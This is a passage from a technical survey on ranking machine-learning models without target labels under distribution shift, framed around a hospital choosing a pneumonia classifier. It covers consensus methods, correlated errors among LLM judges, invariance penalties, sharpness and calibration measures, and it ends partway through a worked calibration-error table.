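Even a perfect error detector may rank models incorrectly, because AUROC only compares answers from the same model. Suppose model A's right answers always score 5 and its wrong ones 10, while model B's right answers always score 1 and its wrong ones 4. AUROC is 1 for both. If A is wrong 20% of the time and B 40%, their average scores are 6 and 2.2, so B wrongly appears more accurate. B's scores could be lower because its writing style is closer to the second model's. In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was also at least as accurate as the first, but a team without labels could not confirm this.

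*CoEval* (2026) tests ranking directly, using a group of language models from different families as judges. Across 573 answers to science questions, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with correctness. The scores also correctly ranked the three models that wrote the answers, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

### Agreement with the pool's consensus

A hospital with no suitable outside reference can use the candidate models themselves as the reference. EnsV averages all the candidates' predicted probabilities, takes the most probable class for each input as its label, and ranks the candidates by how often their predictions match these labels. It can also work with predicted classes alone, so it suits models that don't return probabilities.

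*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* compares this method's regret with that of other selection rules. The DomainNet row averages 12 transfers between image styles, each with 200 candidate models. The results here for CODA, the paper's own method, use no target labels.

| Target data | Source accuracy | Lowest entropy | Consensus (EnsV) | CODA without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
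| iWildCam | 9.8 | – | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 4.3 | – | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| fMoW | 0.8 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Consensus had lower regret than source accuracy on eight of the 12 DomainNet transfers, and its average advantage was small. It did much better than source accuracy on iWildCam and much worse on Camelyon17, but these results are harder to generalise from. The researchers chose datasets from the collection containing these two and fMoW mainly because source accuracy did badly on them, and left out two others on which source accuracy had a regret of only 0.1 points.

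### Near-copies and shared mistakes

Consensus ranking can go wrong if some candidates make the same mistakes. For example, adding an exact copy of model 3, the least accurate at 70%, to the three-model pool at the start of this section moves model 3 from last place to first. Average agreement with the rest of the pool is now 69% for model 1, 66% for model 2, and 76% for both model 3 and its copy.

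Real pools contain many near-copies, such as checkpoints from the same training run. Kim and colleagues looked for them among language models by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Two related Llama models matched on 97% of the questions both got wrong, and two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, matched on 99.9%.

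Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models in general. Removing models that share a company or architecture is therefore not enough to make errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two models that differed only in training seed, and still at 0.24 on average between different models.

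If the average error correlation between k models is ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A larger pool may add little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models were worth about two independent votes, and replacing some of the strongest models with weaker but less redundant ones improved the panel's accuracy.

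When models share mistakes, ranking them by agreement with the consensus particularly penalizes the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That model must therefore have been right where the majority was wrong on at least 6.2% of all questions, and a consensus ranking would count each of these answers against it.

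A strong consensus is more likely to be correct when wrong answers are scattered. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if wrong votes always spread evenly over at least L answers, any answer with more than 1/L of the votes is correct. With two classes, such as sick and healthy, all wrong votes go to the same class, so L is 1 and even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) similarly concludes that agreement between models that share a representation of the input doesn't determine their accuracy.

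A hospital with labelled source data can look for near-copies by checking which models make the same mistakes on that data. It can then form the consensus from one model per group and still score every candidate against it. This won't detect mistakes that models share only on the target data.

### Using consensus to choose which inputs to label

CODA, from *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, starts from the models' consensus and corrects it with a few labels. It first treats the consensus labels as true and estimates how often each model mistakes each class for every other class. It blends these estimates with a cautious default, then calculates the probability that each model is the best. Next, it picks the input whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, asks an expert for that label and updates its estimates. Labeling inputs on which the leading candidates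 agree usually helps little, for the reason given in the theory section.

CODA had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the 26 image and text tasks it was tested on. On more than half the tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. On the tissue slides, where the consensus was misleading, 50 labels reduced CODA's regret from 11.3 points to 0.6. Labeling 50 slides chosen at random worked just as well, with a regret of 0.5, so the benefit there came from having labels rather than from how CODA chose them.

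CODA's choice of model can also get worse with more labels. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its regret was 0.4 points after 50 labels and 56 after 100. CODA had overestimated how balanced the two classes were and switched to a model that gave the same answer for every sentence. Scans from a hospital where few patients have pneumonia are similarly imbalanced, so the hospital should compare CODA's choice with the other shortlisted models on a random sample of labelled scans.

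## Invariance penalties and domain discrepancy as selection criteria

Models that share a shortcut tend to agree, so measuring agreement cannot reveal it. If the source data come from several hospitals, a team can look for shortcuts by checking whether each model behaves the same way at every hospital. A model that relies on a marker found only on one hospital's scans should do better there than elsewhere. If a model instead behaves the same way at all the source hospitals, it has more likely learned what pneumonia looks like and should also work at a new hospital.

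Researchers developed most measures of this kind as penalties to add to the training loss. A team can also use them to select among finished models by computing them for each model and preferring low values. To do this with downloaded public models, a hospital would first have to obtain labelled scans from at least two other hospitals.

### Four measures of invariance

Let Rₑ be a model's average loss on source domain e. V-REx, from Krueger and others, is the variance of these losses over the m source domains:

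V-REx = Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 at three hospitals give a variance of 0.02.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and others proposed, looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every domain. This condition is hard to check. The practical version multiplies the model's outputs f by a number w and measures how quickly the loss in each domain changes as w moves away from 1:

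IRM penalty = Σₑ (dRₑ(w × f)/dw at w = 1)²

The penalty is zero if no hospital could lower its loss by making all the model's outputs larger or smaller. It is positive if the model is overconfident at one hospital and underconfident at another.

Other measures compare the model's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. CORAL compares their means μ and covariance matrices C in two domains a and b. Apart from scaling factors, the distance is

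‖μₐ − μ_b‖² + ‖Cₐ − C_b‖²

where each term is a sum of squared differences.

A team can also train a classifier to recognise which domain an input came from, using only the model's features. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, define

distinguishability = accuracy of the best domain classifier − 1/m

With three hospitals, random guessing is right 33% of the time, so a classifier that names the right hospital for 80% of scans scores 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The domain classifier is the same type as the label classifier, usually linear, so the measure ignores differences that the label classifier could not use.

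### Low penalties without accuracy

A model whose features and logits are always zero gives every scan a 50% probability of pneumonia, so its loss is the same at every hospital. Multiplying its logits by w changes nothing, and its features contain no information about the hospital. All four measures are therefore zero, even though the model is useless. When Galstyan and colleagues trained networks with too strong an invariance penalty, the networks moved towards this state. Their features collapsed, and their error on the source domains rose.

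A large network that fits every training example also has V-REx and IRM penalties close to zero, because its training loss is almost zero in every domain and hardly changes with w. Computing the penalties on held-out source data avoids this problem but does not help with the model that always outputs zero.

### Invariance that ends at the source domains

An accurate model with a low penalty can still fail at a new hospital. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In every source domain, the digit 0 has a red background and the digit 1 has a blue one. In the target domain, the colours are reversed. The source domains are identical, so colour is as invariant across them as shape, and nothing in the data shows whether the task is to recognise digits or colours.

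A model can look invariant even when it uses features that vary between source domains. Suppose a scan has two numerical markers, A and B. At one hospital, sick patients score 2 points higher than healthy ones on A and 1 point higher on B. At another, the gaps are 1 and 2. The gap in the sum of the markers is 3 at both hospitals, so a model that uses the sum looks invariant, but both gaps could be negative at a third hospital. With as many markers as source hospitals, some weighted sum always has the same gap at every source hospital.

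The IRM penalty has a weakness that remains even with an unlimited number of domains. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample by Kamath and others. In hospital terms, haze indicates the right diagnosis for 90% of patients at every hospital, while a marker is right for 89% at one hospital and 60% at another. The two signals err independently, and the labels are +1 for sick and −1 for healthy. The table shows the squared errors of two models with an IRM penalty of zero.

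| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | IRM penalty | V-REx | New hospital, marker right for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses haze only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Uses haze and marker | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.76 |

The model that uses the marker has the lower average source error, so a team that broke the tie by source loss would choose it. V-REx correctly ranks the other model higher, but it would score the two almost equally if the marker were about equally reliable at both source hospitals. Here, the wrong choice would not reduce the hospital's accuracy, because both models predict the class that the haze suggests and the marker only changes the confidence of the model that uses it.

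### Rules that add source accuracy

Since invariance alone cannot rank models, several rules combine it with source accuracy. Ye and colleagues start from a measure they call variation. For each feature and class, they compare the feature's distribution in every pair of source domains, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They take the largest distance for each feature and average over the features. The model's score is

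source accuracy − r₀ × variation

r₀ is the standard deviation of source accuracy divided by the standard deviation of variation, both computed over all candidates within 10 points of the best source accuracy. If the two standard deviations are 2 points and 0.04, a model with 0.04 more variation than another needs 2 more points of source accuracy to get the same score.

The rule comes from a bound on how much worse a model's loss can get in new domains. The bound assumes that a useful feature that is nearly invariant across the source domains stays nearly invariant elsewhere, and that a known function limits how much its variation grows. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted digits, colour might match the label for 90% and 80% of images in two source domains and for 10% in the target. Colour's reliability then varies by 10 percentage points across the source domains and by 80 across all three,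 so variation can grow eightfold. In the red and blue example, no such function exists. A team cannot learn the function from source data, so Ye and colleagues estimate r₀ from the pool.

The rule also measures less variation than the bound requires, because it averages over single features, whereas the bound uses the weighted combination of features that varies most. For example, two features may each have the same distribution at both hospitals but rise together at one and move in opposite directions at the other. The average variation is then zero, although the sum of the two features has a different distribution at each hospital.

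Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, choose the model with the lowest value of

0.8 × source loss + 0.2 × MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between the features of different source domains. One paper considers only models between the 5th and 50th percentiles of source loss, which excludes both very poor models and the ones that fit the source best. It justifies this range with a theorem about the smallest discrepancy between seen and unseen domains that a model can reach if its source loss stays below a limit. The theorem shows that this minimum never rises as the limit is relaxed. But that follows from a looser limit allowing more models, and the minimum could also stay constant, so the theorem does not show that a lower source loss requires a larger discrepancy.

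The next table lists the average target accuracy of the chosen models, in percent. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Office-Home shows everyday objects in four styles.

| Study and rule | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, source accuracy | 84.9 | 75.7 | 67.1 | – |
| Ye and colleagues, with variation | 86.6 | 76.3 | 68.1 | – |
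| Lyu and colleagues, source accuracy | 84.4 | 78.0 | – | 10.2 |
| Lyu and colleagues, with MMD | 84.0 | 78.5 | – | 11.4 |

Ye and colleagues chose among 200 models from five training methods for each of 12 target domains. Selecting by their rule gave a better model than selecting by source accuracy for nine targets, the same model for two and a slightly worse model for the other. The largest gains, of 3.5 and 3.9 points, were on the two collections of artworks.

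Lyu and colleagues chose settings separately for each of 12 training methods. Their rule won for seven methods on PACS, eight on VLCS and nine on Colored MNIST. But on PACS it lost 2.6 to 4.4 points for three methods, and these losses outweighed its gains. On Colored MNIST, its best accuracy was 15.6%, while guessing would achieve 50% on this two-class task.

Chen and colleagues' rule, PAIR-s, uses the penalty that a method minimises in training as evidence about target accuracy. Its score is a weighted sum of the source loss and the penalties, with weights based on the sizes of these losses in earlier runs. Before scoring, the rule removes early checkpoints and runs with low source accuracy. A lower sum should be better, but the published algorithm picks the model with the highest score, so anyone who reuses the rule first needs to determine whether to minimise or maximise it.

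Chen and colleagues emphasise accuracy on the hardest target domain. For models trained with IRM on Colored MNIST, PAIR-s raised it from 9.9% to 24.2%. Accuracy on the two easier domains fell by 5 and 8 points, so the average over all three rose only from 51.6% to 52.1%. On wildlife photographs from four camera locations, IRM's worst result rose from 35.6% to 37.0%, but its average fell from 44.9% to 41.1%. With Fishr, another invariance method, PAIR-s raised the average on both datasets. The experiments on PACS used target labels, so they do not test label-free selection.

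ZooD, by Dong, Muhammad and colleagues (2022), in *ZooD*, ranks pre-trained networks before anyone trains a classifier on top of them. It holds out each source domain in turn and computes

log p(y′ | Φ′, y, Φ) + log p(Φ′ | Φ)

where Φ and y are the features and labels of the remaining source domains, and Φ′ and y′ are those of the held-out one. The first term is high if a linear classifier fitted to the remaining domains gives the held-out labels a high probability. The second is high if the held-out features would be typical of the remaining domains. A density depends on the scale of the features, so networks need comparable feature scales for the second term to be fair.

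Dong and colleagues tested ZooD on 35 networks. The table shows top-weighted tau. LogME holds out no domain and measures how well features fit the labels, while kNN classifies each held-out image by its nearest neighbours in the other source domains.

| Dataset | ZooD | LogME | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| VLCS | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Office-Home | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
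| Wildlife photographs | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| DomainNet | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| NICO, animals | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| NICO, vehicles | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

ZooD ranked the networks well on most datasets, but on five of the seven it was at most 0.03 ahead of LogME. Most of its success there probably comes from measuring how useful the features are, with little contribution from invariance. Holding out a domain helped much more on the wildlife photographs. Scoring all the networks on all the datasets with ZooD took 13 GPU-hours, compared with 35,140 for training and tuning a classifier on each.

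### A test on about 12,000 models

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested many measures on about 12,000 image classifiers in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021). They trained every classifier in the standard way, without an invariance penalty, on PACS, VLCS and RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits rotated by different angles). For each choice of source domains, they drew 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They computed the measures on half of the target images, without labels, and the error on the other half. Their discrepancy measures compare source features with target features, so these measures use more information than penalties computed on source data alone.

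The table gives Spearman's rho with target error, averaged over environments. For the last two columns, Vedantam and colleagues predicted target error from source error and one other measure, fitting either one regression for all environments or a separate one for each.

| Measure | Alone | With source error, one regression | With source error, separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – |
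| Entropy of predictions on target | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Entropy of predictions on source | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Fisher alignment (whether the same weights matter most on source and target) | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm (sensitivity to small input changes) | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Path norm (a measure of weight size) | 0.390 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| MMD between source and target features | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
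| Mixup (how unevenly outputs change between two inputs) | 0.279 | 0.515 | 0.749 |
| Divergence, pairs of classifiers | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |
| Divergence, domain classifier | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Distance between feature means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

Used alone, the discrepancy measures were poor selection criteria. The distance between means and covariances, which is essentially CORAL, had a correlation of only 0.10. Only target entropy did better than source error, by a small margin.

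Several measures ranked models much better when combined with source error, but the regressions that combined them were fitted to known target errors, so these gains required target labels. A separate regression for each environment can fit the weight, and even the sign, to that target. With a single regression for all environments, only three measures improved on source error, and the two divergences made the ranking much worse. The single regression is closer to the situation of a team without target labels, which would still have to take its weights from other datasets.

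Results also differed between datasets.

| Measure | RotatedMNIST | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.744 | 0.625 | 0.732 |
| Entropy on target | 0.853 | 0.557 | 0.662 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.585 | 0.368 | 0.212 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.83 | about 0 | about 0 |

Target entropy beat source error only on the rotated digits, and Vedantam and colleagues suggest a reason. Models trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees have the same source error whether the target digits are rotated by 0 or 15 degrees, but they are more accurate and more confident at 15. If this explains the result, part of entropy's advantage comes from distinguishing between target sets, which would not help a hospital rank models for a single target.

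### Domains that differ but share a classifier

Vedantam and colleagues also tested the Ben-David bound, which adds source error, a divergence and the joint error λ. The full bound had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.51 with target error, depending on which divergence was used. Without λ, which a team cannot compute, the correlation fell to between 0.03 and 0.15. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71, so adding the divergence made the ranking much worse.

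They found that λ was usually small, meaning that one classifier could serve both domains, while the divergence was large. They illustrated this with points on a plane. The source points lie on one side and the target points on the other, so a vertical line separates the domains perfectly. In both domains, one class lies above the other, and a single horizontal line separates the classes. Similarly, a hospital's scans could be darker than the source scans while haze still indicated pneumonia in the same way. A domain classifier would identify the hospital by brightness, but a model that relied on haze would still work.

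Galstyan and colleagues examined where models lose accuracy by splitting the target error into four parts. They keep a model's features fixed and measure four error rates:

- E₀, the model's error on the source domains;
- E₁, the target error of the best classifier that could be fitted to the target features;
- E₂, the target error of the best single classifier for source and target together;
- E₃, the model's actual target error.

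The split is then

E₃ = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

If the four rates are 5%, 9%, 12% and 20%, the last part is the largest, at 8 points (20% − 12%). The features allow a classifier that works in both domains, but training produced a different one. Calculating E₁, E₂ and E₃ requires target labels, so the split can help explain a failure but cannot be used to rank models in advance.

On a version of Colored MNIST, most training methods made the source domains indistinguishable from each other but not from the unseen domain, where error was usually above 80%. The classes remained separable within each domain. The errors came from features that were misaligned between domains and from classifiers that fitted only the source. Error correlated at 0.4 to 0.5 with how distinguishable the unseen domain was from the source domains. At a suitable penalty strength, one method achieved invariance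 across all domains, and its error on the unseen domain fell to 9%, the same as on the source.

On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, by contrast, distinguishability had no correlation with error. For the better models, the largest part of the error was E₁ − E₀, meaning the features themselves separated tumour from healthy tissue less well at the new hospital. As training continued, the hospitals became harder to tell apart, and this part of the error became unstable. Accuracy at one unseen hospital also did not predict accuracy at another, so holding out a hospital to choose a model would not have helped either.

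Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only a linear classifier on the slides. The hospitals remained easy to tell apart, yet the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks differed in architecture and pre-training, so the experiment does not prove that invariance caused the higher error. But a team that preferred the model whose features made the hospitals harder to tell apart would probably have chosen the worse one.

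## Flatness of the loss surface and other measures taken on source data

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when you change the model's weights slightly. A model is flat if its loss hardly changes and sharp if its loss rises steeply. Measuring sharpness requires access to the weights but only one source domain, whereas invariance penalties need more than one.

### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

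Let L(w) be the training loss of a model with weights w, and let δ be a small change to the weights. Average-case sharpness is the expected rise in loss when δ is random noise with standard deviation r:

E[L(w + δ)] − L(w)

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any change of size r or less can cause:

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

At a minimum of the loss, average-case and worst-case sharpness both depend on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss surface in different directions. For small r, average-case sharpness is r²/2 times the sum of the curvatures, and worst-case sharpness is r²/2 times the largest. The two can rank models differently. A model with curvatures of 10, 0, 0 and 0 is flatter on average than one with curvatures of 4, 4, 4 and 4, but sharper in the worst case.

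In the argument for flatness, a shift in the data moves the loss surface sideways without changing its shape. If the surface moves by a distance s, the loss of a model at the bottom of a valley with curvature a rises by as²/2. When s is 0.1, a curvature of 2 adds 0.01 to the loss and a curvature of 200 adds 1. But a real shift can also raise the minimum loss in the valley. If a shortcut feature's correlation with the label reverses at the new hospital, a model that relies on that feature will do badly however flat its minimum is.

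### The rescaling objection

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number therefore doesn't change the network's outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to show that the same function can have arbitrarily high sharpness.

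If a network outputs w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) and is trained with squared error on the single example x = y = 1, any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly and give the same function. The sum of the loss's curvatures along the two weights is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 for weights 1 and 1 but about 200 for 10 and 0.1.

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and others proposed, solves this problem by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, this multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight, and the sum is 4 for both networks.

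Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a model's outputs, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its logits by a large number pushes its loss and sharpness towards zero without changing any prediction. An overconfident model can therefore look flat. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logits for each input by their standard deviation across classes.

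### Evidence in favour of flatness

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, prove that, with high probability,

target error ≤ highest training loss within radius r of the weights + ½ × average divergence between source and target + sampling term

The bound assumes that one labelling function is correct in every domain, which rules out concept shift. The divergence is the same for every model, so for candidates with the same architecture, ranking by the bound means ranking by training loss plus worst-case sharpness. But the bound is very loose, because the sampling term grows with the number of weights. For a network with 23 million weights and 10,000 training images, roughly the size of the paper's PACS experiments, that term is about 50 even if r is a third of the width of the whole weight space, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

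The training method SWAD averages a model's weights over every training step from when validation loss stops improving until it starts to rise. Across five image collections, it raised average target accuracy from 63.3% to 66.9%, with gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points on individual collections. On PACS, it also produced flatter models. Averaging weights has some of the same benefits as combining several models, so flatness may not explain the whole gain.

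Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, divide the space of possible examples into cells. Their upper bound on target loss is the sum of the training loss, a measure of how differently source and target examples are spread over the cells, a sampling term, and 2ε, where ε is the largest difference in loss between examples in the same cell. They then prove an upper limit on ε that rises with sharpness. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and whose output weights alone are trained.

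Zou and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on RotatedMNIST, using four training methods and six random seeds per method. Flatter models were more accurate on the unseen rotations. But they adjusted the sharpness scale of each method before plotting the methods together, so the trend is little evidence of whether raw sharpness can rank models from different methods. In Vedantam and colleagues' much larger test, sharpness had a correlation of only 0.117 with target error.

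### Evidence from modern pools of models

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in several pools of image classifiers, with all models in a pool sharing an architecture. One pool contained 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. Another contained vision transformers first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. A third contained 72 versions of CLIP, almost all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings.

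The table shows Kendall's tau between sharpness and error at the middle of the three values of r tested. A positive number means flatter models tended to be more accurate. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Pool | Sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | worst-case, normalised logits | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
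| From scratch | worst-case, raw logits | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| From scratch | average-case, normalised logits | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-21k | worst-case, normalised logits | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-21k | average-case, normalised logits | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| CLIP | worst-case, normalised logits | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| CLIP | worst-case, raw logits | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
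| CLIP | average-case, normalised logits | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 |

Most of the correlations are close to zero or negative, so preferring flatter models would often have been worse than choosing at random. The exception is average-case sharpness with normalised logits, which ranked the models trained from scratch moderately well. But it failed on the ImageNet-21k pool, and for CLIP on ImageNet-A its correlation changed from −0.33 at the smallest r to 0.23 at the largest. Without target labels, a team could not tell which version of the measure to trust.

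Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mostly reflected training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Higher learning rates tended to produce flatter models. A high learning rate can help a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it damages features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset and that work well on unusual images. The flatter CLIP models therefore tended to be less accurate on the shifted data.

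To see whether large datasets or transformers were to blame, they also trained 200 ResNets, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter models were usually more accurate. Over the whole pool, tau was 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 with raw ones. Sharpness could therefore help a team compare learning rates within one training recipe, but not compare different recipes.

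Fifty copies of the language model BERT were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in random seed, so the learning rate can't explain their results. On one part of HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading clue, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Tau between worst-case sharpness and error on this part was between −0.24 and −0.09, so sharpness didn't identify the models that had avoided relying on shared words.

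### Training for flatness without ranking by it

Training for flatness may improve a model even if measured flatness cannot rank finished models. At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for nearby weights with a high loss, then updates the model to reduce the loss there. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compared SAM with the standard optimiser Adam on four shifted datasets. Average target accuracy was 70.0% with SAM and 66.6% with Adam. Most of the gain came from one dataset of digits with altered pixel values. The SAM runs also used a learning rate ten times Adam's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking flatness.

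Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show how SAM can succeed when sharpness is useless for ranking. They trained small two-layer networks on inputs of 30 values, each 1 or −1, where the label is the product of the first two, and tested them without distribution shift.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did the network trained with SAM generalise? |
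|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| Bias terms | no | no |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

A network with bias terms can memorise its training data and still be as flat as any network that fits the data perfectly. One such network has a separate neuron for each training example and outputs zero for every other input. Another equally flat network uses four neurons to compute the correct rule and makes no errors. Both have the same training loss and sharpness, so neither measure can rank one above the other.

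Networks with simplified layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden values for each input, also have some flattest solutions that generalise and others that do not. Yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to that solution, and measuring the finished network's sharpness would not detect it.

### Soft rank and TopoGeoScore

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness is informative if researchers measure it differently. Their soft rank adds up, over all curvatures h of the loss,

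h / (h + λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A curvature much larger than λ counts as about 1, and a much smaller one as about 0. Rescaling therefore has little effect. In the two-weight example, each network has a single non-zero curvature, 4 or about 200. With λ = 0.01, their soft ranks are 0.998 and 1.000.

On small networks trained on digits and small photographs, soft rank had a tau of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, the difference between loss on new data and training loss. The tau was 0.28 for the sum of the curvatures and 0.08 for the largest curvature. A model can have a small gap because it does equally badly on training data and new data, so ranking models by the gap is not the same as ranking them by accuracy. The experiments also involved no distribution shift, and the correlation weakened for models that had overfitted.

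*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) uses the geometry of a model's features instead of its loss surface. For each class, it links source examples that are among each other's ten nearest neighbours in feature space, then measures the resulting network's complexity, the regularity of its neighbourhoods, and its loops and gaps. The score is a weighted sum of these measurements, and lower is better. The method sets the weights so that rotating the features barely changes the score and shuffling the labels makes it worse.

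Across 21 checkpoints from one CIFAR-10 training run, the score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on the newly collected CIFAR-10.1, and it ranked the best checkpoint first. On corrupted images, the correlation was −0.86 to −0.96 at each of five severity levels. Pooling the levels weakened it to −0.641, because a score computed only from source data can't reflect how severe the corruption is.

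Checkpoints from one run usually improve as training continues, so almost any measurement that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. Hazratian and colleagues measured this effect on a task of classifying research papers by subject. After they controlled for training time and source accuracy, one topological measurement's correlation with target accuracy fell from 0.96 to −0.29, and another's fell from 0.94 to 0.37. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison tests TopoGeoScore against simpler geometric scores but not against source accuracy, so it doesn't show that TopoGeoScore beats that baseline.

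The tests on separately trained models used only five models each. For the ImageNet classifiers, several measurements had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on corrupted images, but they had the same correlation with source accuracy. For the language models, the measurements tracked source accuracy well but tracked accuracy on HANS less consistently.

### One ranking for every target

A source-only score ranks the models in the same order for every target, so it must be wrong somewhere if the true order changes. If the true rankings at two hospitals have a Kendall's tau of t, they differ on a fraction (1 − t)/2 of the model pairs. Any single ranking orders each of these pairs correctly for one hospital and incorrectly for the other, so its average tau with the two true rankings is at most (1 + t)/2. For t = 0.2, this limit is 0.6.

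The CLIP results show that this limit matters in practice. Worst-case sharpness with raw logits ordered 60% of model pairs correctly on ImageNet (tau = 0.20) but only 21% on ImageNet-A (tau = −0.58). The true order of at least 39% of the pairs must therefore differ between the two test sets, so no source-only score can average a tau above 0.61 across the two. Preferring sharp models to flat ones would have improved the ranking on ImageNet-A but made it worse on ImageNet.

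Source accuracy and invariance penalties computed on source data are also limited to one ranking of the models for all hospitals. A proxy that uses target inputs can rank the models differently at each hospital, but a developer who must choose one model before knowing which hospitals will use it has no target inputs.

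## Whether calibration on source data predicts the order on target data

To measure calibration on source data, a team needs each model's probabilities and some labelled source examples, but not the model's weights, which it would need to measure sharpness. If a model is calibrated on the target, its mean confidence there equals its accuracy, but without target labels the team can check calibration only on the source. A team that ranks models by source calibration therefore has to assume that the best-calibrated models will also be the most accurate at the new hospital.

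### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions on source scans.

| Confidence bin | Scans | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of scans |
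|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 65% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 71% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 81% | 4 | 0.8 |
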